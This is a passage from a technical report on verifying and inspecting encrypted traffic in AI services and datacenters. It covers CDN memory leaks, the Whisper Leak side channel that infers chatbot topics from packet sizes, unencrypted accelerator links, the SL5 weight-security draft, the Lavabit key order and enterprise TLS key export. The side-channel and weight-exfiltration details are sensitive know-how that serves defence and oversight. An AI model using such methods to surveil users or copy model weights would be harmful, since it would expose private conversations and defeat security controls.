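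Cloudflare stopped most of the leakage 47 minutes after it received details of the bug. Cloudflare's *Quantifying the Impact of "Cloudbleed"* (2017) estimated that visitors and search engines had triggered the bug 1,242,071 times since September 2016, about half of them in the last five days, when 6,457 sites could trigger it. Search engines had stored some of the affected pages. Cloudflare had more than 80,000 copies removed and found data from about 150 customers in them. The leaks in its sample contained 0.44 cookies each on average and no passwords, card numbers or health records, though Cloudflare acknowledged that it could not rule these out from a sample.

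Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had exploited the bug, but it had logs for only 1% of requests from about the last ten days. For the earlier months it relied on hourly totals and crash records, which would more easily miss a careful attacker. Fortune (2017) quoted Ormandy's view that Cloudflare's first report "severely downplays the risk to customers". He made that comment before the company published its fuller count.

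A similar bug at a CDN in front of a chatbot could expose prompts and answers, since they too pass through the memory of the CDN's edge servers in plaintext. The AI developer could not prevent this by securing its own datacenter or its certificate's private key.

### What an observer without a key can learn

Someone intercepting traffic between the user and the edge has neither the session keys nor access to the edge's memory. They can usually still read the site's name, because browsers normally send it unencrypted in the first message of the handshake. With a CDN, the name identifies the site more precisely than the network address, which many sites share.

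He can also still see the size and timing of the encrypted records. TLS adds a roughly constant number of bytes to whatever it encrypts, so a chatbot that sends its answer one token at a time exposes the approximate length of each token and the pauses between them.

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested at Microsoft whether such patterns reveal the topic of a conversation. They sent 28 hosted models 100 phrasings of a question about the legality of money laundering, repeating each phrasing, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to recognise the topic from sizes and timings alone. Classifiers scored higher if they caught the topic's conversations without raising false alarms, and the researchers put random guessing at about 50%.

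The best classifier scored above 98% on 12 of the 28 models, according to McDonald and Bar Or's table of results, though they write 17. It scored 100.0% after rounding on Mistral Large, 91.2% on Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, 82 to 84% on the Google models, and 71.2% on Amazon's Nova Lite, the lowest. The way a company serves a model also seems to matter, since the classifier scored 98.6% on GPT-4o mini on OpenAI's own service and 93.4% on Microsoft's.

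McDonald and Bar Or also projected how the classifier would perform if only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic. They estimated that for 17 models it could catch 5 to 20% of the relevant conversations without flagging any others, and that for eight of those models it could catch half without flagging any others. Microsoft's public announcement, *Whisper Leak* (2025), concluded that a government or internet provider could "reliably identify" people who ask about sensitive subjects.

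The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the 100% figure suggests. For several models, the figure drops from 100% to exactly 10.5% when the classifier has to catch half of the relevant conversations. A single false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated questions, a fifth of the collection, would produce that number. The 100% therefore seems to mean that no false alarm occurred in a test of about this size, which cannot rule out a true rate of, for example, one in 5,000. At that rate, an observer of 10,000 conversations would flag two innocent ones and, at the 20% setting, have only a one-in-five chance of catching the relevant one. Microsoft cautioned that the projections depend on limited data. The study also covered only one topic and single questions, although McDonald and Bar Or expect longer conversations and more training data to help an attacker.

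Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* collects several studies of related leaks, including one on speculative decoding, in which the system guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them. Easily guessed text arrives in larger bursts. With randomness set low, an observer could identify a user's prompt from a set of 50 known prompts in 78 to 100% of cases, depending on the variant, compared with 2% by chance.

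McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025 and delayed publication until November. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined, and several never answered. All the results predate the fixes and concern models that the developers have since replaced.

OpenAI and Microsoft now add random text of varying length to each piece of a streamed answer, and Mistral does something similar. On Microsoft's service, this lowered the score for GPT-4o mini from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft considers the remaining risk no longer practical, though it is judging its own product. Sending several tokens at once also helps, but not consistently. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sent about 18 at a time, and the score for it was still 84%. Inserting dummy packets roughly doubles or triples the traffic but does not remove the signal.

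An inspector who taps ciphertext at the facility boundary has the same kind of information as this observer. He might recognise that a link carries streamed answers and perhaps estimate their volume, but the padding that protects users from eavesdroppers would also make his estimates less accurate.

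## The links between AI accelerators: mostly unencrypted, with standards that would change that

The accelerators that compute the answer to a user's question exchange far more data with one another than the user sends or receives. Google's commitment to encrypt its customers' data in transit does not cover these links, and other operators have usually left them unencrypted too. Two industry groups now include encryption in their standards for AI clusters, but operators can leave it off.

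### Three networks and what they carry

An AI cluster typically has three networks. Cankaya describes the front-end network as ordinary Ethernet, which carries prompts, training scripts and the scheduler's instructions in and answers out. The storage network connects the machines to the file systems that hold training data and model weights. During training, the machines also use it to save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the unfinished model. As the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out, operators need checkpoints to recover from failures, but each one is also a portable copy of the model. Someone who could read the storage network's traffic in plaintext could therefore copy the model.

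The accelerator fabric is the third network. Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC* divides it into scale-up links, which join the accelerators in a rack, and scale-out links, which join the racks into a cluster through network cards and switches. Scale-up networks can also span a few neighbouring racks, and Google's are much larger. According to Cankaya, more than 9,000 of Google's chips can work together without using a scale-out link.

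The three networks are not always physically separate. In Nvidia's standard cluster design, the scale-out fabric has its own switches, but storage and front-end traffic share switches in some configurations. An inspector therefore can't assume that a cable carries only one kind of data.

The data that accelerators send each other depends on how they divide the work. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *Ultra Ethernet Specification v1.0.2* (2026), an open standard for networks in AI clusters, describes the usual methods. In data parallelism, each group of accelerators trains a full copy of the model on different examples. Each group computes gradients, the numbers that show how to adjust the weights, and the groups combine them so that all copies stay identical. In pipeline parallelism, each accelerator has some of the model's layers and passes its results, called activations, to the accelerator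 with the next layers. In operator parallelism, several accelerators split a large matrix multiplication and add up their partial results.

A model that only answers users has no gradients to exchange, so large, regular gradient exchanges are a sign of training. Cankaya expects that an inspector with access to the scale-out fabric could measure these exchanges directly.

The consortium illustrates the amount of data with GPT-3, a model from 2020 with 175 billion weights in 96 layers. In its example, 24 accelerators share the model, in six pipeline stages of 16 layers, with four accelerators to a stage. They have 200 milliseconds to process an input of 2,048 tokens. The calculation takes about 160 of these, which leaves 40 for communication. In that time each accelerator sends 50 mebibytes (MiB, about 52 megabytes) twice for each of its layers, and once more to the next stage:

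```
50 MiB × (2 × 16 + 1)    = 1,650 MiB, or about 1.7 gigabytes
1.7 gigabytes in 40 ms   = roughly 350 gigabits per second, per accelerator
```

By contrast, Cankaya estimates that a unit of 256 accelerators serving users at full capacity sends less than one gigabit per second to the outside world.

### Why operators have left the fabric unencrypted

Cheng, Wang and Yang, three engineers at China Mobile, told an IEEE standards group in *New Requirements and Challenges of Network Link Security* that traditional datacenters do not protect their east-west traffic. They argued that AI datacenters need to, because models and data could leak from exposed cables and ports. They also wanted any encryption to add only nanoseconds of delay and leave more than 95% of the bandwidth usable, and concluded that no existing protocol could do this.

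Speed is one obstacle. Today's network cards have ports of 400 or 800 gigabits per second, and the next generation will reach 1,600. IPsec and TLS usually run in software, and according to Cheng and colleagues, software cannot keep up with links above about 100 gigabits per second.

AI clusters also avoid using the CPU for these transfers. With remote direct memory access (RDMA), the network card writes incoming data directly into the memory of the accelerator or the application. Software encryption would require the CPU to process all this data, which RDMA is meant to avoid, so the network card or the accelerator has to do the encryption.

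MACsec already runs in hardware, but Cheng and colleagues put its delay at more than 100 nanoseconds on a 400-gigabit link. The designers of UALink, a new standard for scale-up links, aim for less than 1,000 nanoseconds between a request and its response. A request and response that both pass through one switch cross four links in total, so a delay of 100 nanoseconds per link would use 400 of the 1,000.

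Delay matters less in training than in inference (running a finished model). According to the Ultra Ethernet Consortium, training has "low to moderate latency sensitivity" and typically uses messages of a megabyte or more, while inference often uses messages of a few kilobytes and needs faster delivery. In the consortium's example, the accelerators have only 0.2 milliseconds for communication when GPT-3 generates a single token. An operator that encrypted only its training clusters would avoid adding delay where it does the most harm.

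Cheng and colleagues also warn that MACsec reduces usable bandwidth to 72.4% when frames are 64 bytes long. This appears to be the worst case. Such a frame occupies 84 bytes on the wire, including the gap before the next one, and MACsec adds up to 32 bytes, which gives 84/116, or 72.4%. For frames of about 4,000 bytes, the same 32 bytes would reduce bandwidth by less than 1%. Large transfers like those in training would presumably use long frames, so they would lose little bandwidth.

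Large AI jobs also run short of memory for keys, the problem that led Google to develop PSP, because one machine may communicate with thousands of others. The IETF's *EESP Stateless Encryption* (2026), a draft for the IPsec family of protocols, proposes a similar solution. Google's use of PSP between its servers suggests that the overhead of encryption is acceptable on scale-out networks. Scale-up links are faster and more sensitive to delay, so Google's experience does not show whether the overhead would be acceptable there.

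Operators may also have seen little need to encrypt a short cable in a locked building, as Google once reasoned about traffic within its own facilities. Security standards give them little guidance on whether to do so. The Foundation for American Innovation reviewed several of the most widely used standards and found that they were not designed for AI training. The standards rely on points in the network where an operator can inspect traffic and enforce rules, which accelerator fabrics lack. An inspector would therefore have to add equipment to examine even plaintext traffic.

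### Which makers encrypt their links?

Cankaya claims that Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia, AMD's Instinct, and chips from Cerebras and Groq do not encrypt the links between accelerators. Nvidia is the exception, because its confidential computing products can encrypt NVLink. Cankaya concludes that most frontier AI computing runs on unencrypted internal networks.

The claim is plausible, but Cankaya gives no source for it, and it has not been confirmed for any of the five makers. The evidence is strongest for TPUs, because Google excludes these links from its encryption promise, but Google could encrypt them without promising to.

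For AMD and Amazon, as for Google, UALink provides some indirect evidence, since all three sit on the board of the consortium that develops it. According to Synopsys' *Securing UALink*, the consortium originally left security out of the specification because it assumed higher layers would handle it, and added encryption only from draft version 0.7 onward. So these companies did not take encrypted accelerator links for granted a few years ago. But UALink is a shared design for future products, so this doesn't show what their existing chips do. It also has no bearing on Cerebras or Groq, which are not on the board.

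The statement about most frontier computing is even harder to check, because it depends on how much of that computing uses each maker's chips and how many of Nvidia's customers have switched encryption on. To check a particular site, an inspector would need either the maker's specification for that generation of chip and the operator's settings, or access to the traffic itself.

### How MACsec, IPsec, Ultra Ethernet and UALink protect traffic

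With MACsec, each switch along the way handles plaintext. Gradients sent to another rack might pass through three switches, one in each rack and a central one between them. Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI*, which promotes chip designer Rambus's encryption products, acknowledges that the operator has to trust every switch on the route.

Operators mainly use MACsec on links between datacenters, and manufacturers are starting to build it into the optical modules that plug into a switch. If the module does the encryption, a tap on the fibre copies ciphertext, but the switch still has the plaintext.

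IPsec keeps the plaintext out of the switches if it runs from one network card to another. Operators already use it this way for RDMA traffic on some scale-out networks. However, IPsec scales poorly to very large numbers of connections, and it does not distinguish between the jobs or customers that share a cluster.

Ultra Ethernet's Transport Security Sublayer (TSS) addresses both problems. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium published version 1.0 of its specification in June 2025, and its *UE Specification 1.0.3 release notes* (2026) list mostly clarifications and corrections since then. TSS borrows from IPsec and PSP but is compatible with neither. It groups endpoints into secure domains, for example one for each job or customer, so machines working on different jobs can share a network without being able to read each other's traffic.

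The sending card encrypts the contents of each packet and the receiving card decrypts them. Switches need no keys, because TSS leaves the routing information unencrypted. After decryption, the data travels unencrypted from the card to the accelerator inside the server, unless something else protects that path. TSS is optional, so a cluster can run Ultra Ethernet without encryption.

TSS keys sit in a database on the network card. In a product described on Rambus' *Multi-channel Ultra Ethernet TSS Complete Layer (UET-TSS-IP-369)* page, this database is in the card's own memory, and the host specifies only the secure domain for an outgoing packet. SemiAnalysis' *The New AI Networks* describes a trusted fabric service that creates and ends jobs, which can include encrypted domains. An operator that runs the service distributing the keys could presumably save them for an inspector. The cards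 can derive further keys from a domain's keys, so this might take much less record-keeping than a separate entry for every connection.

An inspector without keys may still learn something, because operators can leave parts of Ultra Ethernet's own headers readable for troubleshooting. Packets for a job that runs on many machines carry a job number. If that number is readable, a network tap could sort the traffic by job and measure how much each job sends. Message sizes might then help distinguish training from inference, though an operator could split or pad messages to disguise the workload.

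UALink lets one accelerator read and write another's memory directly, in clusters of up to 1,024 accelerators spread over one to four racks, with cables shorter than four metres. Each group of four lanes carries 800 gigabits per second in each direction. *Introducing UALink 200G 1.0 Specification* (Kalyanasundharam, 2025) describes its security layer, UALinkSec, which encrypts read and write requests and their responses all the way from one accelerator to the other. The switch between them forwards ciphertext, but it can still see which accelerators are communicating because it has to route the messages.

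UALinkSec protects data only if someone enables it, and its check for altered or replayed messages is also optional. With encryption on but this check off, an attacker with a device on the cable could not read the data but might be able to corrupt it unnoticed. SemiWiki reports that UALinkSec uses AES-GCM, a widely used cipher mode that normally includes such a check.

Who controls UALinkSec depends on whether the machine has a trusted execution environment. If it does, the customer's enclave configures the encryption, which protects the customer's data from the datacenter operator and other customers. The operator then probably has no keys to save. Without an enclave, the operator presumably sets up the encryption itself and could keep the keys, provided software can read them from the accelerators.

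| Protocol | What it protects | Where the keys sit | Who sees plaintext |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec | One Ethernet link | In the devices or optical modules at both ends | Every switch on the route |
| IPsec | The path between two network cards or gateways | In those cards or gateways | The machines behind them, but no switch in between |
| Ultra Ethernet TSS | Packet contents between two network cards | In a database on each card | The server behind each card, but no switch |
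| UALinkSec | Memory requests and responses between two accelerators | Presumably in the accelerators; set up by the customer's enclave if there is one | The two accelerators, but no switch |

### What the proposed SL5 standard asks for

All four protocols let the operator decide whether to encrypt. A proposed standard from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, would require encryption on the most sensitive accelerator links. Security Level 5 (SL5) is the highest level in a 2024 RAND Corporation report on protecting model weights. A site at that level could plausibly resist the top-priority operations of the world's most capable states. The task force envisions an operation comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with up to a billion dollars.

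*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft, published as version 0.1 in March. It is meant to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029 for AI developers that choose to pursue it, and no developer is obliged to follow it. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but according to the draft, their contributions do not imply endorsement. The draft is written as additions to NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls, and uses its numbering.

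Under the draft, a developer would build, train and internally use its most sensitive models on a network with no connection to the outside world. The machines that handle the weights would be in still more isolated sections of a datacenter, called Weight Enclaves (distinct from the enclaves inside a processor). Each Weight Enclave must be within a single facility, and the hardware at its boundary must limit how fast data can leave. Thiergart and colleagues do not set a figure for this limit. At one megabit per second, for example, a terabyte of weights would take about three months to get out. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted physical media, which could make it impractical to spread a training run over several sites.

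Control SC-8(1) requires the accelerators in a Weight Enclave to encrypt everything they send over chip-to-chip links, and names NVLink, UALink and custom fabrics as examples. This would protect against someone who attaches a device to a cable or takes over a switch, but not against a compromised host computer that reads the accelerator's memory. The draft therefore also requires data to stay encrypted until it is inside the accelerator, in this order:

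1. The accelerator receives the encrypted data.
2. It blocks the host from the memory it is about to use.
3. It decrypts the data and computes with them.
4. It encrypts whatever the host is to receive.
5. It lets the host access that memory again.

Control SC-28(3) requires the accelerator to keep its keys in a secure component that the host cannot read, so the host cannot log them for an inspector.

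The same control, SC-8(1), requires traffic between facilities to pass through at least two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers. The sending site encrypts the data with one device, then encrypts the result with the other, and the receiving site removes the layers in reverse order. A state that had found or planted a flaw in one manufacturer's product would still have to break the other layer to read the data. Both devices must meet the third of four levels in FIPS 140-3, a US standard for cryptographic hardware. The two-device requirement follows the NSA's own practice, which the agency calls the "Rule of Two".

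If traffic from a Weight Enclave leaves the secured area of a building, the draft also requires physically protected cabling, even when the traffic is encrypted. US rules for rooms that hold classified information require such cabling only for unencrypted traffic.

Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether long-distance links can be secured against the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in a row. They also don't know whether accelerators that meet the requirements will be available in time. Chipmakers need years to develop such features, so developers would have to ask for them while the chips are still being designed.

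## Handing TLS keys to a monitor: Lavabit, TLS 1.3 and enterprise key logs

Whoever holds the keys to a connection can give them to an outsider, voluntarily or under a court order. In the summer of 2013 the FBI wanted information about one customer of Lavabit, a small American email service, and ended up with keys that could expose the traffic of more than 400,000 customers. The customer's name is concealed in the court record, but news organisations widely reported that it was Edward Snowden.

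### The order for Lavabit's keys

*In re Under Seal* (Agee, 2014), the appeal court's opinion, traces the dispute to 28 June 2013, when a magistrate judge authorised the FBI to install a pen/trap device at Lavabit. Such a device records metadata in real time, including login times, network addresses and the senders and recipients of messages, but is not allowed to capture the messages' contents. Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, told FBI agents the same day that he would not help them defeat his system.

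Lavabit, unusually, encrypted its paying customers' stored mail, but the case was mainly about the ordinary encryption of connections between customers and its servers. Levison let the FBI install the device in July, but it was useless without Lavabit's private keys because it could not tell which part of the encrypted stream belonged to the target.

As an alternative, Levison had offered on 13 July to collect the login records and selected message headers himself for $2,000, and to deliver them at the end of the order's 60 days or whenever his schedule allowed. Daily updates would cost another $1,500. The government refused because it wanted the data in real time. Agee added that the government could not have verified the accuracy of what Levison gave it, which mattered because he was plainly hostile to the investigation.

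Three days later the government obtained a warrant for the keys. Levison objected that handing them over would compromise all secure communications in and out of his network. He was right, because Lavabit had only five key pairs, one for each mail protocol, and all customers shared them. The district court still ordered him to hand over the keys. The judge thought it reasonable to expect the government not to collect other customers' data, even though the keys would make it possible.

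Levison then gave the FBI an 11-page printout of the keys in 4-point type, most of it illegible. The court held him and Lavabit in contempt and imposed a fine of $5,000 a day from 5 August. Two days later he supplied usable keys and shut the service down. By then the FBI had lost six weeks of data about its target.

On appeal, Lavabit argued that the pen/trap law did not require a provider to give this much assistance. The appeal court upheld the contempt ruling in April 2014, holding that Levison could not raise this argument for the first time on appeal. Levison, who had no lawyer at the first hearing, had spent only one sentence objecting to surrendering the keys and had never disputed the court's authority to demand them. Stanford Law School noted in its summary that the decision left open whether the statute requires a company to disclose its encryption keys.

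### How one RSA key opens every recorded session

Agee wrote that someone with a server's private key could read communications as they were transmitted and, "in some circumstances", decrypt past ones too. The circumstances depend on how the two sides agreed on their session keys. In 2013 many servers still used RSA key exchange, named after its inventors Rivest, Shamir and Adleman. The server's certificate contains a public key, consisting of two numbers n and e, and the server keeps a private number d. A connection then starts like this:

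1. The client picks a random secret m, computes c = m^e mod n and sends c to the server.
2. The server computes c^d mod n, which gives m again.
3. Both sides derive the session keys from m and from two random numbers that they have exchanged unencrypted.

With numbers far too small for real use, the calculation is:

```
public key:   n = 33, e = 3          private key:  d = 7
client picks m = 4 and sends         4^3 mod 33  = 31
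server recovers                      31^7 mod 33 = 4
```

An eavesdropper who records the connection has c and both random numbers, and lacks only d. The server uses the same d for every client, so anyone who obtains it later can decrypt every recorded session. Replacing the certificate afterwards protects only new connections.

This probably explains why the FBI expected the keys to make its device work. With forward secrecy, a device that only monitored traffic could not have decrypted it with the private keys.

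### Why companies objected to TLS 1.3

Many companies deliberately used this property on their own networks. *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise* (Souppaya, Barker and colleagues, 2024) reports that these companies gave copies of their servers' long-term keys to passive monitoring devices, which could then decrypt past, present and future traffic for as long as a key was in use. Security staff relied on the plaintext to detect intrusions and malware, investigate fraud and find the causes of failures. The arrangement needed only a network tap and a copy of the key, but the key also gave the monitor the unneeded ability to impersonate the server.

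TLS 1.3 ended this practice in August 2018. Stanger's *TLS 1.3 & Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), written for the NSA, explains that the new version no longer supports RSA for exchanging keys, though servers may still use it for signatures. Pomcor's *Protocol-Level Details of the TLS 1.3 Visibility Solution* (2020) notes that the new version also removed static Diffie-Hellman keys, and concludes that companies could not adopt TLS 1.3 until they had another way to inspect their traffic.

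Enterprises could stay with TLS 1.2, but probably not for long. Stanger says that versions before 1.3 will not get quantum-resistant encryption, and that a US executive order requires support for TLS 1.3 by 2 January 2030. *Deprecating Obsolete Key Exchange Methods in TLS 1.2*, a draft by Bartle and Aviram (2024), would also discourage RSA key exchange in TLS 1.2.

### The dispute at the IETF

In September 2016, when the design of TLS 1.3 was nearly complete, a banking industry group asked the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) working group that develops TLS to keep RSA key exchange. The working group did not, and supporters of monitoring looked for a method that would work without it.

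In 2017 the cryptographer Matthew Green, the security engineer Russ Housley and three co-authors proposed static Diffie-Hellman keys for use inside datacenters. The server would reuse one secret number, and the company would give it to its monitors, which could then decrypt any recording of those connections. Clients would need no new software, and could detect the reuse only by comparing the server's public values across several connections. Opponents considered this a serious flaw, because a user could not tell from a single connection whether it had forward secrecy, and nothing would stop a server on the public internet from using the same method.

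Housley and Ralph Droms, another co-author, responded with a TLS extension that required the client's consent. The client would consent to monitoring by including the extension in its first message. The server would then encrypt the session's secrets so that only the monitor could decrypt them, and send them in the handshake, where a tap would record them along with the traffic.

Opponents replied that such consent might not stay voluntary, because a government could order networks to block every client that did not include the extension. They also argued that a company controls its own servers and can copy the plaintext or the session keys there without changing the protocol. The IETF had also decided in 2000 not to design its protocols for wiretapping. Supporters answered that a company reading its own traffic was not wiretapping anyone, and that installing software on thousands of servers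 was much harder than attaching a tap.

The working group discussed these proposals in Prague in 2017 and in London in 2018, but found no consensus for adopting either. Its position doesn't seem to have softened since. Stanger wrote in 2026 that the group "resists enterprise monitoring accommodations", and listed static keys and the larger attack surface alongside this point.

The European standards body ETSI was more receptive, and in October 2018 it published a variant of TLS 1.3 with static Diffie-Hellman keys, at first under the name eTLS. The IETF complained that people would mistake it for a version of TLS, and ETSI renamed it Enterprise Transport Security (ETS). An ETS server's certificate contains a notice that someone else may have access to the key. Ordinary TLS 1.3 software doesn't check for this notice and connects as usual.

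The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, urged companies in 2019 not to use ETS, because users would lose forward secrecy without knowing it. The main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities also has an entry for ETS, which lists the lack of forward secrecy as the defect. The criticism is strongest for servers that the public connects to. Inside a company's network, where the company owns both ends, it could read the data at the server anyway, so the main loss is that a thief who steals the static key can decrypt previously recorded traffic. One advantage of ETS over the earlier practice with RSA keys is that the monitor doesn't need the certificate private key, so it cannot complete a full handshake in the server's name.

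### NIST's two methods

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) looked for methods that work without changing the protocol. Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues (2025) published the final version of NIST's practice guide, SP 1800-37, in September. Housley and staff of JPMorgan Chase and US Bank helped write it. The guide is voluntary, and the project's home page, *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise*, restricts the techniques to traffic within an organisation.

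One method uses bounded-lifetime Diffie-Hellman keys, which are static keys that the company replaces regularly. NIST's *Build Implementation* describes how its laboratory decrypted live traffic:

1. A central server, the key governance platform, generates a Diffie-Hellman key pair for the coming period and sends it to the TLS server and to a decryption device.
2. When the period begins, an agent (a small program on the TLS server) makes the server use this key pair for every new connection.
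3. A network tap copies the encrypted packets to the decryption device.
4. The device combines the server's private key with the client's public value from the recorded handshake and calculates the session keys.
5. It sends the decrypted traffic to an analysis system.

If the company wants to examine traffic later, the analysis system stores the ciphertext and does not need the server's private key. To decrypt a recorded connection, it sends data from the handshake to the key governance platform, which calculates and returns only that connection's session keys. Such a platform could in principle do the same for an outside inspector, releasing keys for individual sessions without disclosing the private key that can decrypt all of them.

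NIST's other method does not change the handshake. The TLS server generates fresh Diffie-Hellman secrets as usual, and an agent copies the session keys as soon as they exist. The agent sends them to the decryption device with the client random, the random number at the start of the client's first message. Because that number is unencrypted, the device can find it in the tapped traffic and match the keys to their connection. The key governance platform also receives a copy and supplies the keys later if someone wants to decrypt stored traffic.

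| | Bounded-lifetime keys | Exported session keys |
|---|---|---|
| Who generates the keys | The key governance platform | The TLS server and the client, in the handshake |
| Who stores them | The platform, the server and the live decryption device | The platform, with copies sent to the live decryption device |
| Who can read live traffic | The decryption device and the analysis system | The decryption device and the analysis system |
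| Who can read stored traffic | The analysis system, after the platform calculates the session keys | The analysis system, after the platform looks up the session keys |
| How much key material accumulates | One key pair per server and period | One set of secrets per connection |
| Who deletes the keys | NIST's description of the builds assigns this to nobody | NIST's description of the builds assigns this to nobody |

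The last row matters most for the security of old traffic. The platform encrypts the keys it stores, and a separate hardware module protects the master key. But as long as the keys exist, somebody could steal them and decrypt the company's recordings. An early draft, NIST (2023), made a key distribution function responsible for retaining the keys. A company that adopts either method would have to set its own date for destroying them.

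NIST writes that exporting session keys maintains forward secrecy. This is true only in the narrow sense that stealing the server's long-term key still does not let someone decrypt past sessions, though anyone who obtains the archived session keys can decrypt them. *The SSLKEYLOGFILE Format for TLS*, an IETF document (Thomson, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, July 2026), contradicts NIST, stating that the guarantee of forward secrecy does not hold if someone records the keys.

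### What NIST tested

NIST built both methods in a laboratory with commercial products. The servers ran two web applications, a database and a mail system, and the clients included Firefox and Edge. According to NIST's *Functional Demonstrations*, a company might need the plaintext to troubleshoot, monitor performance, assess threats or investigate past attacks.

In the build with bounded-lifetime keys, the web and mail servers were virtual machines with two virtual processors each, according to NIST's *E.2 Architecture Implementation*. The tests show that products from different makers can exchange keys and decrypt each other's traffic, but a laboratory this small gives little indication of how the methods would perform with millions of connections.

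The configuration also shows two practical problems. First, the engineers loaded every server's certificate and its key into the decryption device, although the calculation needs only the Diffie-Hellman key. If this was the certificate's private key, as it appears to have been, the device could impersonate the servers, as it could under the old arrangement. Second, the agents work only with certain server software. The engineers had to install the database directly on its machine because no ready-made package used a version of the encryption library that one maker's agent supported. If no agent supported a server's software, its keys could not be collected this way.

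For comparison, NIST also built a version with a middlebox, a device that terminates the client's connection and opens a second one to the server. Like a CDN's edge servers, it reads all the traffic between the two. It doesn't reuse Diffie-Hellman keys, but it needs the certificate private keys of all the servers behind it, and every connection depends on it.

NIST called the builds in its guide compliant with the standards, but the method with bounded-lifetime keys no longer complies. Since Rescorla's 2026 revision of TLS 1.3, a server that reuses a key share does not follow the current standard, although clients must still tolerate the reuse.

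A monitor that has only the server's Diffie-Hellman key can't derive the session keys when a connection combines Diffie-Hellman with ML-KEM, a quantum-resistant algorithm. The client generates an ML-KEM key pair, and the server sends back a fresh secret encrypted with the public key. The monitor needs that secret too. This limitation matters because NIST's *Now Available*, the announcement of the final guide, presents the methods as a way to move to TLS 1.3 and its quantum-resistant algorithms. Exporting session keys still works because the agent copies them after the handshake, whichever algorithms produced them. It therefore looks like the more durable of NIST's methods.

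### What a key log contains

Developers have long had a simple way to export session keys. Many TLS programs can write them to a text file in a format called SSLKEYLOGFILE, which tools for analysing network traffic can read. The format began in the software library that Firefox uses, and other programs copied it informally until Thomson and colleagues wrote it down. Here are two lines from their example, with the long numbers shortened:

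```
CLIENT_TRAFFIC_SECRET_0 cf34899b...b43593a0 e9ca165b...51a34c02
SERVER_TRAFFIC_SECRET_0 cf34899b...b43593a0 4f93c61a...2f90071a
```

Each line has three fields, separated by spaces:

| Field | In the first line | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Label | CLIENT_TRAFFIC_SECRET_0 | Which secret of the key schedule this is, here the one that protects what the client sends after the handshake |
| Client random | cf34899b...b43593a0 | The 32-byte random number from the client's first message, which identifies the connection |
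| Secret | e9ca165b...51a34c02 | The secret itself, from which the reader derives the encryption key |

Both lines have the same client random because they belong to the same connection. The secret in the second line is used to decrypt what the server sends. The 0 marks the first traffic secret in each direction, from which the holder can calculate all later ones. Other labels mark secrets that protect the handshake or that applications derive for their own purposes.

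A log line contains no date, server name or data from the conversation. It also doesn't name the cipher, so a reader usually needs a recording of the handshake as well. With 32-byte secrets, the two lines for each connection take up 308 bytes, or about 308 megabytes for a million connections.

Thomson and colleagues forbid the use of the format in production systems, because a key log "completely undermines the core guarantees that TLS provides". They recommend that developers remove the logging function from the software they release. The rule covers only this file format, so an operator could export its keys in another way without breaking the rule, but the danger would be the same.

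Someone who has the keys while a connection is open can alter messages or insert new ones as well as read them, because TLS uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt a message. A monitor that receives the keys only after the connection has closed cannot do this. Delayed keys would therefore protect the operator from tampering. They would also protect an inspector who did not need to react at once, because the operator could not blame him for anything suspicious in the traffic.

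### How much each key opens

The four things that a server's operator could hand over differ greatly in what they expose:

| What the monitor receives | Recorded traffic it can read | What else it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate private key, with RSA key exchange | All sessions under that key, from all users | Read new sessions and impersonate the server |
| Certificate private key, with TLS 1.3 and fresh key shares | None | Impersonate the server |
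| A key share's private number that the server has reused | All sessions with ordinary Diffie-Hellman in which the server used it | Read and alter open sessions |
| One session's traffic secrets | That session | Alter the session if it is still open |

Under TLS 1.3, the government would presumably ask a provider like Lavabit for session secrets instead of the private key, and could then limit its request to one customer's connections. The provider would have to identify those connections and start logging secrets before the connections took place, so the government would depend on the provider's cooperation.

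A reused key share lets a verifier who doesn't trust the operator check the key directly. The server's public value B is unencrypted in the recorded handshake, so the verifier can compute g^b mod p from the private number b he receives and check that it equals B. If it does, he can calculate the session keys himself. He can check a traffic secret from a key log only by seeing whether it decrypts the recorded data correctly.

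### Keys or decrypted records

Levison offered to hand over records instead of keys, but his offer was rejected. It would have protected his other customers completely, because the FBI would have received only the login times, addresses and headers it was entitled to. But the FBI would have had to trust him to provide complete, unaltered records.

A monitor that has the keys and its own recording of the traffic can check for itself whether the operator has left out a connection. The recording shows how many connections there were, and each full handshake has its own client random, so the monitor can tell if the operator supplies no secret for one of them. If the operator hands over only decrypted records, it can omit a connection without the monitor noticing.

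A monitor that holds a traffic secret sees whole conversations, because the secret cannot be limited to selected messages. An inspector who wants to know only whether a customer used a particular model would also see that customer's prompts or the answers. Lavabit's case was more extreme, since the FBI wanted metadata about one person and received the means to read every user's messages.

Companies that follow NIST's guide avoid this conflict because the monitor works for them and is allowed to read the traffic anyway. They control the servers their agents run on and have no reason to deceive themselves. The operator of an AI datacenter would also control the agent that exports the keys, but it would have a reason to deceive an inspector if it were violating an agreement. An outside inspector could therefore use NIST's method only with a tap that the operator can't manipulate. He could then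 choose a few recorded connections at random and request the secrets for only those. This would expose fewer customers, but he could read everything in the connections he chose.

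## TLSNotary and DECO: proving what an encrypted session contained without giving up the keys

Cryptographers have developed protocols that let one end of a TLS connection show selected parts of the session to a third party and keep the rest secret. They designed these protocols for ordinary web users, such as someone who wants to prove her bank balance without showing her payments. A customer of a chatbot service could use the same protocols to prove what the service told her.

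### Why a transcript alone is weak evidence

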